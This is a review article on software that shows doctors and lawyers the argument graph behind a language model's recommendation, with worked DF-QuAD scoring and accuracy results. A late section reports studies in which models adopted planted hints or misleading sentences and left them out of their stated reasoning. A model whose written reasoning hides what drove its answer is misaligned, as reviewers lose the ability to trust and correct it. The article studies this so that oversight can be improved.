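# Expert oversight of language-model recommendations in medicine and law: what transparency and contestability can and cannot deliver

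## The proposal and the six claims it depends on

Doctors and lawyers now bring questions about real cases to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model returns a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a conclusion about what the law requires. The doctor, lawyer or judge who receives it, called the reviewer here, can accept, change or reject it and is answerable for the decision either way. Some computer scientists propose software that would lay out the arguments for and against each recommendation, let the reviewer correct them, and recalculate the recommendation after every correction. Whether this would make decisions safer depends at least as much on how the people using the software behave as on how the software behaves.

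*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches a simple case in which a model recommends that a doctor prescribe medication X. The recommendation is based on two arguments, that the patient's symptoms match condition Y and that X treats Y effectively. But the doctor knows of a contraindication that neither argument mentions, a circumstance that makes the drug unsafe to give to this patient.

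With an ordinary chatbot, the doctor sees a paragraph of advice, perhaps with reasons attached. She can ignore it, or type in the contraindication and ask again. The second answer may well be better, but she has no assurance that the chatbot will give the new fact the right weight, or that the reasons it displayed had much to do with its answer. In the proposed system, she would add the contraindication as a third argument that attacks the second. A fixed procedure would then recompute the result. The conclusion might change to avoiding X and looking for an alternative, though Vasileiou and colleagues write only that the new argument would "potentially" flip it.

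### Why a fluent wrong answer is hard to spot

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. This roughly follows the definition in the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales. According to the guidance, a chatbot outputs the combination of words that the model predicts is most likely, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

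Language models produce medical and legal advice the same way they produce other text. Their training text contains a good deal of medicine and law, and a second stage of training turns the raw predictor into something that answers questions. A doctor who types in a case gets a likely continuation. Nobody writes a rule into the model about when to give medication X. Some clinical products first search guidelines and journal articles and build the answer on what they find. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use language models, partly through note-taking tools.

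*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models make plausible errors. The researchers asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They prove that a model's error rate when it generates text is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from erroneous ones. A model sorts spelling well and seldom misspells because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model that comes out of the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage could in principle teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use give a point for a right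 answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

Language models learn spelling reliably but can get isolated facts wrong, such as a person's birthday. A rare drug interaction or the holding of an obscure case is presumably a fact of this kind. A model's text can therefore be factually wrong without the misspellings and broken sentences that would put a reader on guard in a careless colleague's work. These errors are even harder to notice in specialist subjects. *Do No Harm?* (2026) points out that clinical errors of this kind are written in the field's own vocabulary and with coherent logic. The UK Judiciary's guidance similarly warns judges about submissions that seem persuasive and well written but prove on closer reading to contain substantive errors.

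Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, built pairs of medical answers that differ by a small factual edit, such as changing patients "with" head injuries to patients "without" them. Three biomedically trained annotators judged a sample of 120 pairs, with a retrieved passage of evidence to help them. Their majority verdict scored 53.3% on macro F1, which averages performance on the true and the false answers. Coin-flipping would score about 50%. The low score needs some discounting because the benchmark kept only errors that had already fooled a language model acting as judge, three annotators are very few, and about 14% of the planted errors in the sample were unsupported additions that nobody could call false. A doctor reading about her own patient would also have more information than a retrieved passage.

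Recognising machine prose is easier, but it does not show the reader which sentences are wrong. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to real questions about drug treatment, evaluators identified the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'.

A recommendation can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is true. Wu and colleagues tested language models and clinical search tools on 100 cases reconstructed from doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test not ordered or a follow-up not arranged. Likewise, in the opening example, the symptoms do match Y and X does treat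 Y. The recommendation is dangerous because of what it leaves out, and the reader can't tell from the answer that anything is missing.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal in its present form comes from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. In their method, called ArgLLMs, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores the strength of each. A fixed formula then combines the scores into a verdict. The user can inspect and edit the argument graph, which consists of the arguments, their scores and the links between them. Freedman and colleagues objected that the reasons existing language models print may not be the ones that produced their answers, and that a user who disputes an answer by prompting again has no guarantee of getting the intended result.

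Freedman and colleagues close by calling the method "an ideal candidate" for high-stakes decisions, including medical and legal ones, in which domain experts would supply "arguments of their own". Their experiments support a much narrower conclusion. On true-or-false claims drawn from three sets of questions, one of them taken from medical board examinations, ArgLLMs were broadly comparable in accuracy with simpler ways of prompting the same models. On the medical claims, the largest model they tried, GPT-4o, reached 85% when asked directly and 83% with the best version of the argument method. No doctor or lawyer contributed arguments, and the paper lists human evaluations as future work. The suggestion about medicine and law is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one to investigate.

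Freedman and colleagues describe their arguments for and against as being in the spirit of an earlier position paper on how software should support human decisions, Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software behaves like Bluster, and Miller reviews research in which people either ignored such software's recommendations or followed them when they were wrong. He proposes "evaluative AI", which behaves like Prudence. In his example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. For whichever diagnosis the doctor wants to consider, it lists the features for it (such as the lesion's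 location and occasional bleeding) and against it (such as its asymmetry and a recent change of colour), but it need not recommend one.

ArgLLMs computes a verdict and shows the arguments behind it, so in Miller's terms it is a Bluster. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports behavioural experiments on a version of evaluative AI. Participants who used it decided more accurately than those who received a recommendation and relied less on the machine, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often. That result favours leaving the verdict out. It may not apply to ArgLLMs, which includes one, because Miller's concern was that people fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it.

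Miller also raises an objection to his own proposal that applies to both designs. People who do not engage with recommendations and explanations may not engage with evidence either. He answers that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows the way they already reason, but he concedes that it will probably demand more effort and that users may like it less. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for medicine and law provided that the decision maker has time to explore the options, a condition that is hard to meet in a busy clinic.

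### The six claims

The argument that this kind of software would make decisions safer needs six things to be true.

1. The recommendation follows from a structure that a person can read.
2. The structure shows what a reviewer needs in order to judge the recommendation.
3. A correction moves the recommendation as the reviewer intended.
4. Experts supply corrections that make the recommendation more accurate.
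5. Experts notice wrong recommendations instead of deferring to them.
6. The reviewed decision is safer than the available alternatives.

The example of the doctor and the contraindication shows what happens when each claim fails on its own. If claim 1 fails, the arguments on the doctor's screen don't produce the recommendation, so editing them won't change it.

Suppose the recommendation does follow from the arguments, but they omit the patient's kidney function, or give the effectiveness of X a strength of 0.9 with no source for the number. Claim 2 then fails, because she can read everything and still be unable to judge it. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest how much checking depends on having the right source. A strong language model looking for planted errors scored 91% when it had the correct passage to check against and about 35% when it had a wrong one. The experiments tested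 a model, not people, but a misleading source is an obvious problem for a human reviewer too.

Claim 3 fails if she adds the contraindication and the system still recommends X because the new argument was too weak to change the result. Claim 4 fails if the system accepts her correction and she is mistaken. A system that responds faithfully to corrections also responds to bad ones, so if the contraindication comes from an outdated guideline, the system will stop recommending X even though it is the right drug.

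Claim 5 can fail even when nothing goes wrong with the software. For example, a tired doctor may sign a recommendation because it looks sensible. The tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking is called automation bias, and doctors are susceptible to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians became more accurate with a model's help but also adopted some of its wrong advice.

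Claim 6 can fail even when the other five hold, because review takes time and introduces its own mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 6 of those 10 errors but also overturns 7 of the 90 correct recommendations. That leaves 11 wrong decisions, one more than without review.

Each claim will hold only to some degree, and the shortfalls compound. A wrong recommendation is repaired only if the structure exposes the problem, the reviewer notices it, her correction is right, and the system responds to the correction. If each of these happens nine times in ten, independently of the others, the repair succeeds only about two times in three.

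Claims 1 and 3 concern software. A mathematician can prove them for a particular formula, and Freedman and colleagues proved properties of this kind. Claims 4 and 5 concern people, and only studies of doctors, lawyers and judges at work can settle them. Claim 2 concerns both software and people. Anyone can list what a graph contains, but whether that is enough depends on who is reading it and about which patient. Claim 6 concerns how the software and the reviewer together compare with an alternative.

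Proofs about the formula cannot show whether a tired doctor will read the graph. In 2026, Vasileiou and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ArgLLMs, still listed the main questions as open: how easily people can find and correct mistakes, whether the corrections carry through the reasoning, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors than those of the human or the machine alone, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work unaided.

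### What "safer" means

One way of deciding is safer than another if its final decisions are wrong less often and do less harm when they are wrong. A system that removes ten trivial errors but adds a fatal one is not safer, even though it makes fewer errors.

Wu and colleagues offer a workable way to measure this in medicine. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action on a scale from 1 to 9. It is an error to omit an action rated 7 or above, or to recommend one rated 3 or below. Errors are worse the nearer the rating is to either end of the scale, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was. The method scores written plans for potential harm and does not measure what happened to patients. In law, the same definition would count, for example, advice based on an invented precedent as an error, weighted by the harm to the client.

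Trust in advice is different from the advice's accuracy. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 people rate medical answers by doctors and by a language model. The model's answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate scored about as well, on average, as the doctors' answers. The participants were lay readers and the model was an older one, but the results show a clear gap between how good advice seems and how good it is. Trust is also different from reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) explains that trust usually means a willingness to rely on a system, while overreliance is a behavior that may have other causes, such as a wish to avoid responsibility.

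Satisfaction with a tool can rise for similarly poor reasons. A better paper trail is more useful because someone can later trace which argument led to which decision and perhaps prevent the next mistake, but it doesn't help a patient who has already taken medication X.

Whether a reviewed decision is "safer" can also depend on what it is compared with. In tests by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. In their randomized study of 101 American physicians, those with access to a language model wrote better plans than they did with conventional resources alone, but scored below many AI systems working without a doctor. A reviewed decision can therefore be safer than an unaided doctor's but less safe than an AI system's.

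## How a recommendation is computed from arguments

ArgLLMs and most later systems use a fixed formula for the last step to try to satisfy claim 1, that the recommendation follows from a structure a person can read. The formula is simple enough to check by hand.

### The argument graph

An argument graph is a set of short texts joined by arrows. One text, the root, states the option being considered, such as "give drug X". The others are reasons, and each has an arrow to the text it supports or attacks, which can be the root or another reason. For example, "X relieved symptoms in trials" would support giving the drug. "The trials left out patients over 75" would attack that reason, and so count against the drug only indirectly.

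Every argument also has a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for how strong it is before its supporters and attackers are considered. Researchers call this structure a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It is "quantitative" because of the scores and "bipolar" because arguments can both support and attack. Formally, a QBAF is written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments, R⁻ is the set of attacks, R⁺ is the set of supports, and the function τ gives each argument its base score. Each attack or support is an ordered pair (a, b), meaning that a attacks or supports b, and no pair belongs to both sets.

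In ArgLLMs the graph is always a tree. Every argument except the root supports or attacks exactly one other, and there are no loops. This makes the calculation easy, because it can start with the outermost arguments and work inwards to the root. The outermost arguments keep their base scores because nothing supports or attacks them. An argument's score after the calculation is called its final strength.

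### From base scores to a final strength

Most of these systems calculate final strength with DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago and three colleagues published in 2016. It begins by pooling the strengths of an argument's supporters into one number and those of its attackers into another. If one side has n arguments with final strengths v₁ to vₙ, then

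pooled strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments gets 0, and a single argument keeps its own strength. Two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same calculation gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so the result never exceeds 1. Ten arguments of 0.3 combine to 0.97, more than a single argument of 0.9. The formula gives the same result even if all ten repeat one point in different words.

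DF-QuAD then moves the argument away from its base score. Call the base score b, the pooled support S and the pooled attack T.

- If S is greater than T, final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − T).
- If T is greater than S, final strength = b − b × (T − S).
- If S and T are equal, final strength = b.

An argument's score moves towards 1 if its supporting arguments are stronger and towards 0 if its attacking arguments are stronger. The difference in strength between the two sides is the fraction of the remaining distance that the score moves.

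Suppose "give drug X" has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument with a strength of 0.8 and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the score rises by 0.2 of the distance from 0.5 to 1. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A system that recommends anything above 0.5 would recommend the drug.

The 0.6 means only that the argument for the drug scored higher than the argument against it, not that the drug has a 60% chance of helping. If the root starts at 0.5, its final strength is above 0.5 exactly when pooled support exceeds pooled attack, so scores of 0.61 for the drug and 0.60 against it would also have led to a recommendation.

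The figure also depends on the formula. A common alternative, the quadratic energy model, adds the strengths on each side instead of multiplying them, and it shrinks small differences. It gives the same drug a final strength of about 0.52. When Freedman and colleagues tried it in place of DF-QuAD, accuracy was similar but slightly lower.

### ArgLLMs step by step

ArgLLMs begins by prompting a language model for one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. The prompt tells the model to reply "N/A" if it can find no convincing argument. With one layer of arguments, the graph has three texts, including the claim. With two layers, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of its own arguments, bringing the total to seven texts.

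In a second prompt, the same model is told to act as an analyst and state, from 0% to 100%, its confidence that each argument makes a compelling case. The model's own estimates become the base scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of obtaining these scores, and simply asking for a number has performed well against more complicated methods.

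DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength, and ArgLLMs classifies the claim as true if that strength is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues chose this threshold because it suited the task, and they did not tune it.

The claim itself also needs a base score, which can be either a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments affect the result, or the model's stated confidence that the claim is true. This choice can affect the final score more than the arguments do. In one illustration, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives the claim a base score of about 0.71. With a base score of 0.5, the same arguments would have produced a final score of only 0.575.

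Claim 1 holds for ArgLLMs in the limited sense that anyone with the graph can repeat the arithmetic and get the same recommendation. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules are also its explanation. Readers can't recompute a chatbot's final answer from its printed reasoning in this way, because the answer is just more generated text.

But the guarantee applies only once the graph exists. A language model's output is partly random at the settings Freedman and colleagues used, so a second run on the same case could produce different arguments and scores, and a different recommendation. The graph shows how a score of 0.8 affected the recommendation, but not why the model produced that score.

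Claim 1 does not hold for some systems that display an argument graph. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compares the designs of several systems, which differ in how they reach the final decision. ArgLLMs compute the decision with a formula and a threshold. In other systems, including one that Han and colleagues built, a formal procedure marks which pieces of evidence to accept, and a language model then reads the evidence and the marks and writes the answer. A reviewer can inspect the marks, but the answer need not follow from them. A hospital considering such a product would have to ask which kind it is, since the two could look identical on screen.

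Using a formula to make the decision need not reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues gave the same generated arguments to a formula and to a language model on a set of questions about debates. The formula was right 78.4% of the time. The language model was right 75.1% of the time when given the whole graph with its scores, and 73.9% when given only the text of the arguments.

### How accurate ArgLLMs is

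The original accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier. They are still worth a close look, because they show how much of the work the arguments did. The medical test consisted of 500 claims, half of them true, and GPT-4o's full results were these:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the claim is true | 85% |
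| Asked to reason step by step first | 85% |
| Asked for its confidence in the claim | 82% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at that confidence, one layer | 83% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at that confidence, two layers | 80% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5, one layer | 74% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5, two layers | 76% |

The gap between 85% and 83% is ten claims out of 500 and could easily be chance. The drop from 85% when GPT-4o answered directly to 74% when the verdict depended only on the arguments is much less likely to be chance. The version that scored 83% started from the model's confidence in the claim, which would have scored 82% without any arguments. The arguments therefore added about one percentage point with one layer and took away two with two layers.

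This complicates claim 1. A doctor reading the more accurate version would see two sensible arguments and might assume they explained the verdict, even though much of it came from the number attached to the root. The explanation is still faithful because that number is visible, but the number is an opinion given without reasons.

ArgLLMs did better on claims built around popular misconceptions, where the open model Mixtral scored 81% with an argument graph and 77% when asked directly. Results also varied a good deal with prompt wording.

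Newer tests are less favourable to the original method. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B sort 750 claims into true, false and uncertain, where guessing would score 33%. The model was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly, but only 58.5% with an argument graph and scores from the same untrained model. In the graph condition, the claim always started at 0.5.

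They then trained the part of the system that scores the arguments. During training, the system calculates a verdict with DF-QuAD, compares it with the correct answer, and adjusts the scorer to reduce the error. No person has to say what score each argument deserves. The version that had done best on separate validation claims reached 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best model trained to answer directly. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims it scored 46.0%, below the best direct model's 48.5% but well above the 40.6% of the untrained graph. (These three figures average the accuracy on true, false and uncertain claims, because most claims in the set were false.)

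The researchers also checked whether the scorer put sets of arguments in the expected order of quality. Training reduced agreement with that order from 0.88 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This matters to anyone who has to read the graph, because scores that produce better verdicts can apparently describe the arguments less accurately. Adding the expected order to the training goals raised agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims dropped back to 58.4%.

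Han and colleagues, a separate group, ran ArgLLMs with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 2,186 questions from six collections of debates and discussions, ArgLLMs scored 65.7% at best, compared with 74.4% for the model asked directly. They used the neutral starting score, which had been the weaker option on medical claims with GPT-4o, so a different starting score might have narrowed the gap.

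Their own method did better, with 78.4% accuracy. It writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate, scores each argument's truth separately from its relevance, and uses a second model's estimate of the answer as the root's starting score. Starting the root at 0.5 instead cut accuracy to 74.8%. The arguments helped most when the second model had low confidence. When that model was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

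These results suggest that using an argument graph from an untrained model usually reduces accuracy somewhat when the decision depends on the arguments alone. A trained scorer or a good starting estimate can restore the lost accuracy. None of the newer tests used medical cases, so they don't show how a current model would do on the claims used to test GPT-4o.

### ArgEval: one graph per treatment

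ArgLLMs builds a new graph for every case and answers only true-or-false questions. Doctors more often have to choose among several treatments, and the reasons for and against each are largely the same from one patient to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduced ArgEval, a system that builds its graphs in advance from clinical guidelines and reuses them.

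The researchers applied the method to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four European, British and American guidelines. They selected the relevant pages by hand, and a language model then went through them section by section and listed 179 treatments. The researchers kept nine, all of them single treatments rather than combinations, and each mentioned in at least three of the four guidelines. The nine included surgery, two schedules of radiotherapy and several kinds of chemotherapy.

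For each treatment, a language model then reads every guideline passage that mentions it and writes a general argument graph, made up of arguments for and against the treatment, each with a base score. Because the graph is written before any patient is considered, each argument comes with a condition for when it applies, stated first in ordinary language and then in a form that software can check. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain responsible for a vital function such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a 0-to-100 measure of how well someone manages everyday life.

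When a patient arrives, a language model reads the case description and fills in a form with age, Karnofsky score and any other details the conditions mention. The software checks each condition against the form and deletes the arguments that don't apply, along with any arguments that support or attack them. DF-QuAD then calculates a final strength for each treatment from the remaining arguments. The doctor gets a ranking of the nine treatments and a graph for each.

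This arguably makes ArgEval more predictable than ArgLLMs. Two patients with the same entries on the form always get the same recommendations, because the model writes no new arguments for each patient. But a mistake in a general graph affects every patient who meets the condition. For the same reason, a single correction can also apply to later patients.

The test used 360 short patient descriptions written by a language model, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. Sex was a decoy, since it normally has no bearing on treatment. Nine treatments for each patient gave 3,240 recommendations to check. A set of rules, which a clinical oncologist had advised on and reviewed, labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

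The main measure was the label match rate, the share of final strengths that fit their labels. The best version of ArgEval scored 0.8818 with the open model Qwen3-30B. The same model scored 0.8630 when it rated each treatment directly from the relevant guideline passages and the patient's description.

This lead is small, about 61 recommendations out of 3,240, and it comes from the best of eight versions that the researchers tried with that model. The others scored between 0.63 and 0.88. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, all eight versions scored lower (0.44 to 0.85) than asking the model directly (0.8775). A hospital would have to choose a version before knowing which one worked best.

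The measure is also lenient. A strength between 0.5 and 1 fits "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 fits "maybe recommended", and one between 0 and 0.5 fits "not recommended". Dejl and colleagues made the bands overlap to reflect real uncertainty in medicine and to avoid penalising a method for the scale it uses. But a strength of 0.6 counts as right for two of the three labels. If the end points count, 0.5 fits all three, so a system that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect score while giving the doctor no useful information.

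For that reason, the second measure deserves at least as much attention. It compares a system's ranking of the treatments with the ranking that the labels imply, and 1 is a perfect match. The best version of ArgEval scored 0.977, and the model asked directly scored 0.953. Both results measure agreement with a set of rules on invented patients who differed in only four relevant ways. They do not show how ArgEval would handle a real patient with a complicated history, or whether its recommendations would help patients live longer.

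The root's starting score also mattered in ArgEval, but in the opposite direction. With few exceptions, ArgEval did much worse when the model estimated a base score for each treatment than when every treatment started at 0.5. Dejl and colleagues suggest this is because a treatment can be good in general and still wrong for a particular patient. ArgEval's model has to set the starting score before there is a case, whereas in ArgLLMs the model sets it after reading the case.

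ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). Its best version used 2.65 million input tokens and 1.38 million output tokens for all 360 patients, including building the graphs. Asking the same model directly took 17.83 million input tokens and 5.44 million output tokens. The researchers' adaptation of ArgLLMs to the task, which built a new graph for each patient and treatment, used at least 78 million input tokens and more than 21 million output tokens, and it matched no more labels than the direct answers did. These totals exclude the step that produced the list of treatments, which all the methods shared, and human work such as selecting the guideline pages and an expert's help in writing a template for the arguments.

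### ArgRAG, ArgMed-Agents and ArgLLM-App

ArgRAG takes its arguments from documents instead of from the model's memory. According to *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026), the system searches for evidence on a claim, works out which passages support or attack it, and calculates the claim's final strength without extra training. Passages can also support or attack one another, so the graph may contain loops. If it does, the system has to update the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing. Each argument is a passage that the reviewer can look up.

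The accuracy results are discouraging so far. Han and colleagues gave ArgRAG and an ordinary language model the same passages on three sets of claims. With five passages per claim, ArgRAG scored 63.5%, 68.7% and 81.0%, while the language model scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 84.4%. In its standard form, ArgRAG gives every passage a base score of 0.5, so a clinical guideline starts with the same score as a carelessly written web page. Replacing those scores with a model's estimates helped somewhat, but ArgRAG was still less accurate than the language model.

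*ArgMed-Agents* (2024) is a medical system that uses a different kind of graph. Several copies of a language model exchange arguments about a clinical decision, following a template for clinical discussion, and the software records which arguments conflict. A solver then selects a consistent set of arguments to support the decision. Each argument is either selected or not, rather than given a strength between 0 and 1. The paper reports higher accuracy than other prompting methods on complex clinical problems. It also reports that the explanations increased users' confidence, though confidence does not measure accuracy. It presents its theoretical guarantees only as conjectures.

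Other researchers have tried to improve the arguments by using more than one model. *MArgE* (2025), for instance, merges the argument trees of several language models and tests the result on the same three sets of claims used to test ArgLLMs, including the medical one.

ArgLLM-App is a public website for trying the method. The example claim in *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) is that Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030. The site draws the graph as boxes, with green arrows for support and red arrows for attack. Users can change a base score with a slider, add arguments, or upload PDFs for the model to use. They can also choose among three formulas for computing final strength.

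The site stops at two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming its users, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. If the model fills every place, there are 73 boxes, including the claim. A doctor could read a structure of that size, but few would do so between appointments. The paper demonstrates the software but reports no accuracy tests or user studies.

### A test on legal decisions

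Han and colleagues included a legal test among their six collections of debates. The model takes the arguments in a US Supreme Court case, with any mention of the result removed, and predicts whether the petitioner (the side that brought the case to the Court) won.

ArgLLMs was right in at most 65.2% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the same model asked directly. The method that Han and colleagues designed for debates reached 81.0%, a clear improvement on the direct answer, but two methods without any argument graph did better. Asking the model to reason step by step scored 81.6%, and asking it five times and taking the majority answer scored 83.6%.

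As in the other tests, ArgLLMs started from a neutral score of 0.5. It also had to write its own arguments about a case that two sides had already argued in full, which may have added little and left out a good deal. A design that works from the existing arguments seems better suited to law, and the result for the debate method also suggests this.

Predicting who won also differs from giving legal advice. A prediction can be right for bad reasons, for instance because the judges' questions reveal which side they favour. A lawyer advising a client needs to know whether each argument relies on a real precedent and applies it correctly, which this test did not measure.

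In law, an advocate's skill can also affect the outcome. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much the advocate's quality changes a language model's tendency to agree with a legal position, and whether models can tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. Both questions matter for an argument graph because, if the model writes a polished argument for one side and a clumsy one for the other, and then scores them partly on polish, DF-QuAD will turn that difference into a recommendation.

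## What an argument graph reveals and what it leaves hidden

A doctor who can repeat the arithmetic behind a recommendation may still be unable to judge whether the recommendation is good. Claim 2 is that the graph shows her what she needs to make that judgment. Whether it does depends partly on what "shows" means, because people use several easily confused words for it.

### Transparent, explained, faithful and auditable

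A system is transparent if people can see what it consists of. Its output is explained if reasons come with it. The explanation is faithful if those reasons determined the output. The process is auditable if someone else can later use a record to check each step and its source.

A system can have any of these properties and lack another. An open language model is transparent because anyone can download it and read its billions of internal numbers, but a doctor would learn nothing from them. A chatbot that recommends medication X and adds a paragraph of reasons has given an explanation, but that explanation may not be faithful. If a hospital stored every prompt and answer, along with the guideline passages the chatbot cited, an auditor could check each citation without learning whether the cited passages had produced the advice. In ArgLLMs, by contrast, the graph faithfully explains the final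 score, but the model writes the arguments from memory, so an auditor may have no document to check them against.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. An argument graph in ArgLLMs is sufficient by design, because the formula uses only what is in the graph, but the design does not guarantee that the graph is complete. Even a complete graph could lack a fact that the doctor learned from talking to the patient and never typed in.

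### What written reasoning leaves out

The case for argument graphs is strongest when the alternative is the reasoning that chatbots write. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained to write out their reasoning before answering mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), summarizing the results in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, report that the rate was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the same research and adds that these models are still more faithful than models without this training.

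Tests on medical questions have found similar gaps. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions modelled on the American medical licensing examination. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

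In a second test, the researchers removed one step of the stated reasoning at a time and asked the model the same question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on its stated reasoning than it looks, because a good argument often survives the loss of one of its reasons. Some test of this kind is still necessary. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, and that a checklist of good reasoning cannot detect this.

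Linzmayer and Elhadad compared a model's written reasoning with its final response to the user. They added one misleading sentence to each medical question, either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong answer was right. Something similar can happen in a hospital when clinicians copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it reads like established history. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion.

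On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' working mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. These rates look much better than those of Chen and colleagues, but they count any mention, including one that dismisses the sentence. The visible responses mentioned the added sentence in 7% to 90% of cases. GPT-5.4's responses omitted the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of the responses that omitted it had adopted the wrong answer. Since the leading commercial providers withhold the full working, a doctor would usually see only the response.

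Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical facts in the questions. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", and a small open model still reasoned about the acute form. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying than the unchanged answers, because two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. However, most of these models were small.

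In law, a citation looks like stronger evidence because lawyers expect the cited authority to have decided the point. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) told seven open models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. The study then kept the facts but changed the legal question, for example by asking whether the same events violated the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights instead of the right to private life. The verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of European human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the pair of questions.

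An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both provisions or neither. Each of these figures also comes from only about 30 cases, and some of the changes were noise. In one of the European tests, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. The study gives lawyers good reason to doubt that a correct citation explains a verdict, but it does not measure precisely how often the cited provision has no effect on the verdict.

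Better training can make a model's written reasoning more faithful. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal judgments. Legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases so that the outcome should change. A model trained on explanations that reasoned forward from the facts responded to these edits markedly more often than one trained on explanations written to fit a known judgment. However, a reviewer still can't tell from reading the reasoning whether it is faithful.

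### Does scoring arguments reveal what drives the model?

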